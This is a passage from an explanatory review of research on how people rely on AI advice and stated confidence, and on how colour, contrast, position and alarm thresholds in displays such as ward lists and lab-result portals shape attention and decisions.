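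Predictions by human experts also had this effect. The third study used imaginary situations, such as a job candidate deciding whether to attend another interview after one company had predicted whether they would. People made the choice equivalent to taking only B in 11% of cases with no prediction, 27% with an AI's prediction and 37% with a human expert's.

In the last study, people played five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always predicted "both", so anyone who took only B got nothing. Fewer people took only B as the rounds went on, but 31% still did in the fifth. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because players changed their choices to match its predictions, which stayed the same throughout.

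## Stated confidence, explanations and the user's own certainty

Someone who consults a model often has little basis for judging its answers except how confident they sound. But the confidence a model expresses, its accuracy and the user's own certainty can each change without the others. For example, a chatbot might answer every question in the same assured tone, get 60% of them right, and leave its user 90% certain of each answer.

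Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To help users decide which answers to doubt, it also needs *discrimination*, meaning that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. If it instead attaches "90%" to half its answers and "30%" to the other half, and each half is right at the stated rate, it is equally well calibrated and has good discrimination.

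### When the AI is nearly always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five experiments on how people's certainty changes when they can consult an AI. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details they thought would rarely appear in online text, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong.

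In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the first one. This time the rates were 44% without the AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

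| How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request; participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

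Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so they must have given some of its wrong answers where they would otherwise have answered correctly. Lenient marking may explain part of the loss. The researchers accepted "a car" for a question about a character's vehicle, so someone with a vague memory could be right, while someone who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" was presumably wrong.

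Only one experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. With money at stake, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. People without the AI had a good idea of how little they knew, since their average confidence of about 30 was close to their accuracy of 28%. People with the AI had an average confidence of about 76 but were right only 10% of the time.

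Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who can get a fluent answer lower their standard for how much they need to know before answering. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, that people believed the AI. Under these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who is 74% sure should answer. The mistake people with the AI made was being that sure. By the same rule, people without the AI probably answered too often, since they were 38% sure on average but declined only 21% of the questions. They lost about 1 cent per question, while people with the AI lost about 6 cents.

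The researchers also argue that participants couldn't have been delegating sensibly when they followed the AI, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that someone had picked questions to make it fail, just as Shaw and Nave's participants didn't know that their chatbot was rigged. Three stronger models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a bad answer they have no particular reason to doubt, but they can't show how often a current chatbot would mislead them.

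#### Requested and displayed advice

Making people ask for the AI's answer, rather than showing it automatically, made little difference. When asking was optional and no money was at stake, people asked on about 5.3 of the six questions, so automatic display could add advice on less than one more question per person on average. Accuracy was 7% with automatic display and 11% when people had to ask, but these figures come from separate experiments, and the difference may be chance.

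#### The effect of money

Money made people ask for advice less often (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in the experiment without confidence ratings). It also made people with the AI more accurate, but it didn't consistently make them more willing to decline. In the experiment with confidence ratings, people were told about the payments only once, at the start, and money had no significant effect on declining. The two later experiments repeated the payment rule with every question, and in those, people with the AI declined about 6 percentage points more often with money than without it.

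Some participants may have looked up the answers, and the researchers didn't record whether they did. But in the two later experiments, money did not improve accuracy among people without the AI, who could have looked things up just as easily. So the gain among people with the AI probably came from ignoring it more often.

### When advice contradicts the user

In an experiment published in August 2026, people became less confident after seeing AI advice, which seems to contradict these results. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the experiment, by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation with another player, each of 440 participants decided how much money to give that player and predicted how much they would receive. They rated their confidence, saw what they believed was an AI's estimate,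 and made a final prediction. The researchers had set the estimate above or below each person's own. Confidence fell more among participants who rejected the advice.

The two findings are compatible if people had different starting points. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, everyone had just committed to a prediction, and the advice always contradicted it. In the film experiments, many people probably had only a vague hunch, and the AI gave them something to write down.

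The same advice can raise one person's confidence and lower another's. Suppose an adviser who is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions disagrees with someone, and the two make errors independently. The disagreement multiplies the odds that the person's first answer is right by 30/70.

| Confidence in first answer | Chance it is right after the adviser disagrees | Better choice | Confidence in final answer |
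|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | Keep it | 63% |
| 60% | 39% | Switch | 61% |
| 50% (a pure guess) | 30% | Switch | 70% |

The person who rightly keeps their answer loses the most confidence, and someone who was guessing becomes much more confident by switching. A larger drop in confidence among people who rejected advice therefore doesn't mean the advice harmed their judgement. The experiment also had no group that made a second prediction without advice, so some of the drop may have another cause.

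Marcoccia and colleagues find it surprising that their participants became more confident, because conflicting information normally makes people less sure. But they didn't ask participants for a first answer, so they can't tell how often the AI contradicted what people already thought. Repeating the film experiment and asking for a first answer and a confidence rating would show whether the people who gained confidence were mostly those who had been guessing.

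In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, people's own confidence was a useful guide to whether they should follow the advice. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly.

### How users come to overrate themselves

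Advice that doesn't contradict anything can raise people's confidence in their own abilities. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In the first experiment, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4. Those who requested one already tended to have less confidence in themselves and more in the AI, so simply comparing them with those who declined can't isolate the effect of the advice.

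In the second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the AI's plan. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who chose to get the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) discusses an experiment by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues with 246 people. Those who solved law-school reasoning problems with a chatbot scored about 3 points above a comparison figure for people without one, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves the most, but this pattern shrank or disappeared with the chatbot.

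Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and that the effect lasted after the AI was no longer involved. Immediate feedback on people's answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

However, overestimating one's own competence can also lead to under-reliance. In a study of 249 people that Koch describes, those who did so tended to reject advice they should have accepted. The effect may depend largely on where the confidence comes from. A doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis made alone has a reason to ignore the software, but if the doctor feels sure because the software agrees, that is a reason to stop checking.

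### What explanations add

A language model's internal confidence is the probability it gives its chosen answer over the alternatives, which users don't normally see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this confidence the model's written explanation conveys to users. They showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were right on 50–63% of the questions, because the researchers had chosen many on which the models' internal confidence was low.

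People tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Their confidence was also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal probabilities. When the researchers varied the length of the explanations, people were more confident in answers with longer ones, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. People may treat length as a sign of expertise because a person who can write more about a subject usually knows more about it, but a language model can write a long explanation whether or not its answer is right.

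Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer. They gave 27 people up to 16 Raven puzzles, which involve finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their own answer after seeing each. The explanation was either a written argument or a map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI.

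| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. The explanation then raised their confidence by only 0.2 points, with no further gain in accuracy. Since the explanation always came last, some of that rise may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time.

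In a second experiment, the same researchers gave 80 people law-school reasoning questions, chosen so that the AI was right on 60%. This time written explanations helped. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while people who also saw explanations from ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, more than the AI alone. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5% without explanations.

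A likely reason is that readers could check a written argument against a written question, much as the highlighted path made it easy to check a maze. With a Raven puzzle, they would have to translate the words back into shapes. The quality of the explanation also seems to matter. Another group saw explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal's earlier law-school experiment, and got only 55.5% right. But each group had 20 people, and this experiment didn't measure confidence in the answers, so it can't show whether that confidence rose with accuracy.

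People may also rely on an explanation instead of checking better evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts checked factual claims with an AI's help and could open the evidence behind its verdicts. They opened it less often when the AI also gave a written explanation, though they turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Someone convinced by a wrong explanation may therefore never see the evidence against it.

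### What a confidence score can do

Showing a confidence score beside each output could help people decide which outputs to accept. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites research by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it.

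Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may not improve decisions. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when its confidence was high. Their decisions were no better overall, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

Suppose a model is 90% confident on 50 cases and 60% confident on another 50, and is right exactly that often. Two users, Anna and Ben, are each right on 65 of the 100 cases working alone. Anna does worse on the cases where the model is less confident, while Ben does better on them.

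| | 50 cases at 90% confidence | 50 cases at 60% confidence | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Anna alone | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Ben alone | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Anna, following the model only when it is confident | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Ben, following the model only when it is confident | 45 | 35 | 80 |

Both users accept the confident answers and use their own judgement on the rest, which looks sensible. Compared with accepting everything, Ben gets five more answers right and Anna gets five fewer. Anna knows that the model is weak on those 50 cases, but she is even weaker on them. For her, rejecting the unsure answers is under-reliance, although the score encourages it.

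A low score could still help Anna if she has options besides substituting her own answer, such as ordering another test, asking a colleague or spending more time on the case. Her own confidence might also reveal a few of the 50 cases where she knows better than the model. To predict whether a display will help, a designer therefore needs to know both whether the score is calibrated and how accurate users are when the model is unsure.

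### Learning to correct a misleading score

If a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low, people may learn to adjust for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 online participants. On each of 50 trials, people watched coloured dots for one second. They also saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the percentages meant.

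The AI was right half the time in every group, but its stated confidence was reasonable in one group, too high in a second and too low in a third. In a fourth, the AI was more often right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy on trials 1–10 | Accuracy on trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

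People learned to correct for an AI's overconfidence about as well as they learned to use reasonable confidence. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Learning to use a reversed confidence signal was much harder. Late in the experiment, 44% of the people given that signal were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

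Li and Steyvers model a person's belief with this formula:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right. *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. A person who took the score at face value would have *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. The estimated averages at the start were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, so a typical person would take a stated 90% almost at face value, as about 89%, but give too much credit to lower scores, reading 50% as 65% and 20% as 41%.

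After each trial, the person compares *v* with the result, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the model, *b* changes by a fraction of the difference, and *w* by a fraction of the difference multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence. So a confident mistake lowers both *b* and *w*, while a mistake at 50% confidence lowers only *b*, because the log-odds are zero. To learn the reversed signal, people had to push *w* below zero. Those who learned it averaged −2.15. The others ended with *w* near zero, which means they had stopped using the score without discovering that it was informative.

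These conditions were good for learning because people got feedback on every answer within seconds, and the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have been 97% accurate. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a prediction was right, and may never hear about some patients. The film participants also had little chance to learn, because they saw only six questions.

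### Hedges and emphatic words

Chatbots often convey confidence in words, which leave more room for misunderstanding than a percentage or a forecast range. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They prompted three models released in 2024 to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain" in answers to multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4o used a phrase that expressed near-total certainty, its answer was wrong 15% of the time. The figures for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 were 39% and 49%.

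GPT-4o was at least slightly more accurate when it used emphatic phrases, but the Llama models weren't. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work that found English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. This pattern resembles the reversed signal that many of Li and Steyvers's participants failed to learn.

The models' phrasing also varied by language. GPT-4o used weak phrases in most of its Japanese answers and emphatic ones in 80% of its Mandarin answers. The extra hedging in Japanese may not protect speakers from over-reliance. The researchers showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. They may have read a Japanese hedge as ordinary politeness,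 since Japanese speakers hedge more in general. A developer who simply translates an English warning could therefore weaken it.

Hedging can also make people reject good and bad answers alike. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in a model's answers and less likely to accept them, but no more accurate. If most of the model's answers are right, people who become equally wary of all of them will reject more right answers than wrong ones.

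Hedges work better when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, using recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told an AI which piece to place but couldn't see what it did. With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. When the messages described the piece precisely and hedged on wrong placements, participants accepted 36% of the wrong ones and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

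But the researchers had added those hedges themselves, knowing which placements were wrong. They also tried a realistic version that hedged when the model's uncertainty was high. That uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. Given a random wrong placement and a random right one, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. People still took the hedges seriously and so doubted placements that were correct. The researchers concluded that such hedges can do more harm than good.

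Steyvers and colleagues had more success with hedges based on a model's internal confidence. When the wording of an explanation matched that confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The results probably differ because the models' internal confidence was more informative on those questions than on the puzzle. A developer can measure this before adding hedges by checking how often the model is wrong when its internal confidence is low.

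## Colour, contrast and position: how urgency cues work

A confidence score or a hedge can only help someone who reads it. On a crowded screen, colour, contrast and position influence what people read early, late or not at all. If sepsis software turns one patient's row red on a ward list, a nurse will probably look at that row first, whether or not the software is right.

The red row could make the nurse notice the patient sooner, judge the patient to be sicker, or go to that patient first. Each of these effects can happen without the others. A nurse may spot the row at once but dismiss it because it reflects yesterday's blood test. Another may believe the patient is seriously ill but first stop to help someone who has fallen. Most experiments measure only one or two of these effects.

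### Why one red item stands out and twenty do not

An item's salience depends on how much it differs from the items around it. *On the role of top-down and bottom-up guidance in conjunction search* explains that in many models of visual search, the visual system compares each location with its neighbours on features such as colour, then adds up the differences. A single red row on a white list differs from everything near it, but when twenty rows are red, many sit next to other red rows and look much like them.

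*Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search for a target among varying numbers of other objects on a screen. If the target has a unique colour, extra objects add little or no search time. If only a combination of features identifies it, such as a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical ones, each extra object typically adds 10–50 milliseconds.

On a ward list of 40 patients, a nurse can find one red row at a glance. If 20 rows are red, the nurse can skip the other 20 but has to read the red ones to find the most urgent patient, which takes a minute at three seconds a row. *Visual Perception and Pre-Attentive Attributes in Oncological Data Visualisation* (Fusco, Granata and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which highlighting everything has the same effect as highlighting nothing.

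People's goals also direct their attention. Woodman describes an experiment in which people looking for a green target were slowed by irrelevant green dots but not by white ones. Egeth and Bacon proposed that irrelevant items distract people more when they are looking for anything unusual than when they are looking for a particular feature. A nurse scanning for trouble may therefore notice a red row immediately, but may miss it when looking up one patient's potassium level.

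Researchers still disagree about how far people's goals can override salience. *Parallel or clump-wise serial?* describes this dispute as central to the field for the past 30 years. Theeuwes (2023), in *The Attentional Capture Debate*, argues that people avoid being distracted by a salient item only when a hard search makes them concentrate on one small area at a time and the item falls outside that area. If so, someone reading small print in one corner of a screen could miss a bright warning in another.

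Features that are easy to spot are not always easy to read accurately. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026), people detected an odd item best when it differed in area, and differences in hue worked better than differences in brightness or saturation. Differences in length were only moderately easy to spot, although people read lengths very accurately. A large red circle may therefore draw attention to a patient effectively but show the patient's level of risk poorly. The ranking of features also varies with the display. *The Now and Then* (2026) describes experiments by Mairena and colleagues in which blur was the most effective way to emphasise part of a chart, followed by size and then colour, but people responded more slowly to size when there were more distracting items.

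### Fast and slow decisions with charts

Noticing an item is only the start of a decision. In *Decision making with visualizations*, Padilla, Creem-Regehr and colleagues (2018) propose a model of what follows. In one of their examples, a viewer sees a bar chart with two bars, A at 2.4 and B at 1.9, and has to decide whether their average is closer to 2 or to 2.2.

1. Salient features attract the viewer's attention. Here, one of them is the tick mark at 2.
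2. The viewer forms a mental description of the picture, such as two bars of different heights.
3. The viewer matches this description to a familiar kind of chart. Knowing how bar charts work, they understand that height stands for a value.
4. Putting the two together gives them a message, that A is about 2.4 and B about 1.9.
5. They relate the message to the question, which may take some mental work, such as calculating an average.
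6. They decide, and then act.

A viewer asked to average two bars with values of 2.4 and 1.9 can see that their midpoint is near the prominent tick mark at 2 and quickly answer 2. A slower viewer calculates (2.4 + 1.9) / 2 = 2.15 and answers 2.2, which is correct. Padilla and colleagues define a fast decision as one that uses little working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and work with at once, and a slow decision as one that uses much more.

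In the model, working memory can influence every step except the part of the first in which salient features draw attention involuntarily. People can still choose where to look next, and they can correct a first impression later if they have the time and knowledge to do so.

In an experiment, Cheong and colleagues showed people a house on a map of wildfire risk and asked them to choose whether to stay or leave. The way the map showed uncertainty affected their choices when they had 5 seconds, but not when they had 30. Mary Hegarty and colleagues found in an experiment with weather maps that making the relevant information stand out more changed where people looked, but improved their judgements only after they had learned how to read the maps.

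Salience can also mislead people who have the correct information in front of them. In an experiment by Eric Stone and colleagues, icons showed the risk of standard and improved tyres, while the text gave the total number of drivers, five million. The icons made the standard tyres look twice as dangerous, although the actual difference in risk was about 3 in 10 million. People were willing to pay $125 more for the improved tyres when they saw the icons than when they read the same information as text.

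Padilla and colleagues built the model by adding fast and slow decisions to the psychologist Steven Pinker's earlier model of how people understand graphs. They then looked for support in a selective review of studies with a wide range of aims. Much of the support is indirect, so the model is better supported as a way of organising findings than as an account of what happens in the mind. It still gives a reason to expect colour to matter most to users who are hurried or don't know what the colour stands for.

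### Looking sooner without responding sooner

Highlighting something can make people look at it sooner without changing how they examine it. *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (2024) tracked people's eyes while they monitored several drones for critical situations. Participants looked at the affected drone's icon sooner when the display highlighted it, but they didn't look at it significantly more often or for longer, or return to it more.

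Einhäuser, Neubert and colleagues (2024), in *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase*, tested whether looking sooner leads to a faster response. Twenty people watched a small square in the middle of a screen and pressed a button to show whether its gap was on the left or the right. On one trial in eight, a second square appeared to the side, and they had to report whether its gap was at the top or the bottom before going back to the first. The gap was so small that they had to look straight at it to see it.

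The alert was a frame around the second square, together with a tone. The researchers varied the frame's contrast and the tone's loudness, each in eight steps. All 20 people tended to look at the alert sooner as the contrast rose. But once they were looking at it, they took about 10–20 milliseconds longer to press the button with the strongest frame than with the faintest. The two effects largely offset each other, and higher contrast did not significantly shorten overall response time. A louder tone drew people's eyes just as effectively and did speed up their responses.

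The delay may have occurred because people looked at the frame first and then had to shift their attention to the square inside it. A bright frame can also make the area inside it look darker, which would have made the dark square harder to see. A thick red border around a number on a monitor might cause similar problems.

Einhäuser and colleagues tried two remedies. In one experiment, they removed the frame after a fixed time, between 25 and 800 milliseconds. Average responses were fastest when it lasted 200 milliseconds. Shorter frames drew people's eyes more slowly, and longer ones delayed the response after the eyes had arrived. In another experiment, an eye tracker let the researchers change the frame's contrast while the eyes were still moving towards it. People responded faster when the contrast was high before they looked and slower when it was high afterwards, so the best combination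 was a strong alert that faded on arrival. (With the quieter tone, the harm from high contrast afterwards fell just short of statistical significance.)

These results don't support making alerts faint, because people responded faster to a fairly strong frame than to a very faint one. The delay is also far too short to matter to a nurse reading a list, though it might matter more in a task that requires many rapid responses. A frame that disappears after a fifth of a second would be risky on a ward, where nobody may be looking at the screen. Participants in these experiments were watching constantly and expected frequent alerts. They also had to deal with every alert before anything else, so the experiments can't show whether a brighter alert changes what people choose to do first.

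Greater salience can have a much larger effect when people have to spot a gradual change. Fusco and colleagues describe a study of anaesthesia monitors with an added triangle, whose size varied with the probability that the patient's vital signs were changing. Doctors using it detected critical changes 14 seconds sooner on average than with a standard monitor, and missed 11% of them rather than 19%. But the triangle also gave them a calculated probability, so its visibility may not explain all of the improvement.

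### Red highlighting and the same student paper

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, tested whether a warning makes the same piece of work look worse. They asked 214 university teachers to grade a Chinese student paper on online education, which the researchers had written to be of medium quality. Each teacher first saw a report from an invented AI detector that gave the paper's "AI content" as either 7% or 87%. About half the teachers at each level also saw four of the paper's sentences in red, all formulaic but without obvious mistakes.

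The last column of the table shows the size of the interaction, which is how much the effect of the red condition depended on the detection rate. The measure is partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect accounts for after excluding variation due to the other effects.

| Average rating | 7%, no red | 7%, red | 87%, no red | 87%, red | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0–100) | 73.3 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 51.6 | 0.135 |
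| Overall quality (1–10) | 6.83 | 6.50 | 5.02 | 4.26 | 0.015 (not significant) |
| Language (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.19 | 4.05 | 2.89 | 0.052 |
| Originality (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 2.12 | 0.046 |
| Logical structure (1–7) | 4.49 | 4.37 | 3.53 | 2.89 | 0.048 |
| Intention to intervene (1–7) | 3.40 | 3.72 | 4.89 | 5.66 | 0.024 |

The detection rate had the largest effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.745 for the score out of 100, compared with 0.228 for the red condition. Without red, the paper scored about 13 points lower at a detection rate of 87% than at 7%. The red condition lowered the score by only 1.4 points at 7%, which could be due to chance, but by 9 points at 87%. Teachers in the red condition were also more inclined to ask for revisions, remind the student of the rules on AI or request an explanation of how the paper was written, again mainly at 87%.

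Not all of this can be attributed to the colour, because the reports in the red condition were also worded differently, presenting the marked passages as needing manual review. Teachers may have reacted to the wording, the red or the way the report singled out particular sentences. An experiment that varied these separately could distinguish their effects.

A low mark for originality may be fair, rather than a sign of over-reliance, if the teacher has good reason to think the student didn't write the paper. Logical structure is a better test of over-reliance, because an argument is equally sound whoever wrote it. Teachers rated structure lower too, but they may not have judged it separately. Their ratings of language, originality and structure were so closely related that all three may mostly reflect one overall impression.

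The sizes of these effects may not carry over to ordinary grading. All the teachers judged the same paper, and only 16 of them had ever used an AI or plagiarism detector. The two detection rates, 87% and 7%, were far apart, and the teachers knew nothing else about the student. Every teacher saw a report, so the experiment can't show whether the high rate lowered the marks, the low rate raised them, or both. It measured what teachers said they would do, so we don't know whether they would really confront a student or deal with that student's paper before others.

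### Laboratory results that look more urgent than they are

Patients who see their laboratory results online can tell that a number is outside the standard range but may not know whether that is dangerous. Someone reading an unfamiliar risk score has a similar problem.

In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 1,618 American adults to imagine receiving three test results, shown as points on a line with the standard range marked. One version of the line had a harm anchor, an extra mark well outside the range labelled "Many doctors are not concerned until here". Other versions left out the anchor, used coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high", or used a colour gradient.

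| Result just outside the standard range | Plain line | Coloured blocks | Colour gradient | Extra mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT, a liver test: urgency (1–6) | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.56 | 3.08 |
| ALT: would seek urgent care | 55.8% | 58.1% | 48.2% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine, a kidney test: urgency | 4.09 | 3.99 | 3.91 | 3.52 |
| Creatinine: would seek urgent care | 56.7% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Platelets: urgency | 3.72 | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.66 |
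| Platelets: would seek urgent care | 50.0% | 53.3% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

For the liver and kidney tests, the extra mark made people less alarmed and much less likely to say they would call a doctor urgently or go to hospital. It didn't significantly change how they judged seriously abnormal results, so it helped them tell minor problems from major ones. It had little effect for the platelet test, possibly because even a modest departure from the standard range can matter on that test.

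The mark probably worked because it showed people a threshold for concern as well as one for normality, rather than because it stood out. This also makes it risky if the threshold for concern is wrong. Doctors may disagree about where to put it, and a level that is harmless for most people could be important for a patient with a particular condition, who might then wrongly decide to wait.

Colour alone was less helpful in an experiment with real patients. Fraccaro, Vigo and colleagues (2018), in *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals*, showed 20 kidney-transplant patients sets of 28 invented results. The patients chose whether to call a doctor immediately, arrange an appointment within four weeks or wait for their next one in three months. With a display based on the website that many British kidney patients use, they chose correctly 52% of the time. They chose correctly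 55% of the time when the display added coloured bars, and 45% when it grouped the abnormal results together, also with colour. The differences were not statistically significant.

Thirteen of the 20 patients underestimated the need for action at least once. With each display, two or three patients thought a life-threatening set of results could wait three months. The patients had the most trouble with results that needed attention soon but not immediately, which they judged correctly no more than 30% of the time.

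With so few patients, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But the colours may not have helped, because red showed only that a result was outside the standard range, which is common in people with chronic illness. Two tests of kidney function were abnormal in both the urgent and the less urgent cases, and a major difference between the cases was the potassium level. A patient who didn't know that potassium was important would have seen several red results in either case.

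The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Patients who never underestimated the need for action made fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) before deciding, with an overall median of 11 compared with 32 for the others. These patients may have known which tests to look for. The number of fixations did not differ significantly between the three displays.

*Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion from 39 studies. Visual cues can make results clearer, but they can also exaggerate small deviations or fail to convey that a result is serious. A colour that means "abnormal" can cause both problems, because it looks the same on a trivial result and a dangerous one.

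### Position and the order of reading

Unlike an urgency colour, which can be left off, position applies to every item in a list. Some patient is always in the top row, even on a day when none is in danger.

Sultanum and Setlur (2026), in *Not Always Top-Left*, studied the order in which people read dashboards, which are screens that combine several charts, figures and pieces of text. Sixteen employees of a technology company each looked at four of eight dashboards and described the order in which they would read the parts, which gave 64 reading orders. Of these, 42 began with the title, 17 with a logo followed by the title, and five with an eye-catching chart near the top or top left.

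After that, people generally read from left to right and top to bottom, though their paths varied more as they went on. Striking charts often changed the order, but mainly when they were near where people were already looking. On one dashboard, a very prominent chart at the bottom still came last or nearly last in six of eight reading orders. On another, four of eight people read the boxes of key figures only after the charts. They seem to have overlooked the boxes at first, since some said nothing about the colour or size made them stand out.

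A red warning at the bottom of a long page could therefore go unread for some time, especially if the user has to scroll to reach it. But people in this study were describing a sensible order for reading an unfamiliar screen while a researcher recorded each step. Someone who opens the same dashboard every morning may go straight to one figure. The researchers also chose several dashboards for their unusual layouts, and they measured reading order rather than decisions.

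There is much less evidence that urgency cues change which case people deal with first than that they change where people look or how worried they are. Fusco and colleagues describe research by Pollack and colleagues on displays that help doctors prioritise hospital patients. Prioritising patients took less mental effort when the display used colour or position to emphasise how ill they were. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the doctors saw the right patients first.

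Moving urgent items to the top also disrupts the layout that daily users have learned. Woodman describes experiments in which people found a target faster when the objects around it were in an arrangement they had seen before, even though they didn't recognise the arrangement. The benefit lasted for weeks. A list that re-sorts itself whenever a risk score changes puts the highest score where people look first, but a nurse can't rely on finding a particular patient in the usual place.

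## Alarms and graded alerts

An alarm turns a continuous signal into a yes or no. Sepsis software, for example, sounds an alarm when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. Patients with sepsis tend to score higher than other patients, but the two groups' scores overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also sets off more false alarms.

The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 invented patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. It assumes the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of the same width.

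| Threshold | Sepsis cases caught, of 20 | False alarms, among 980 others | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| High | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Medium | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Low | 19 | 196 | 9% |

The last column is the *positive predictive value*. At the medium threshold, the software detects 90% of the sepsis cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18, or about 16%, are true.

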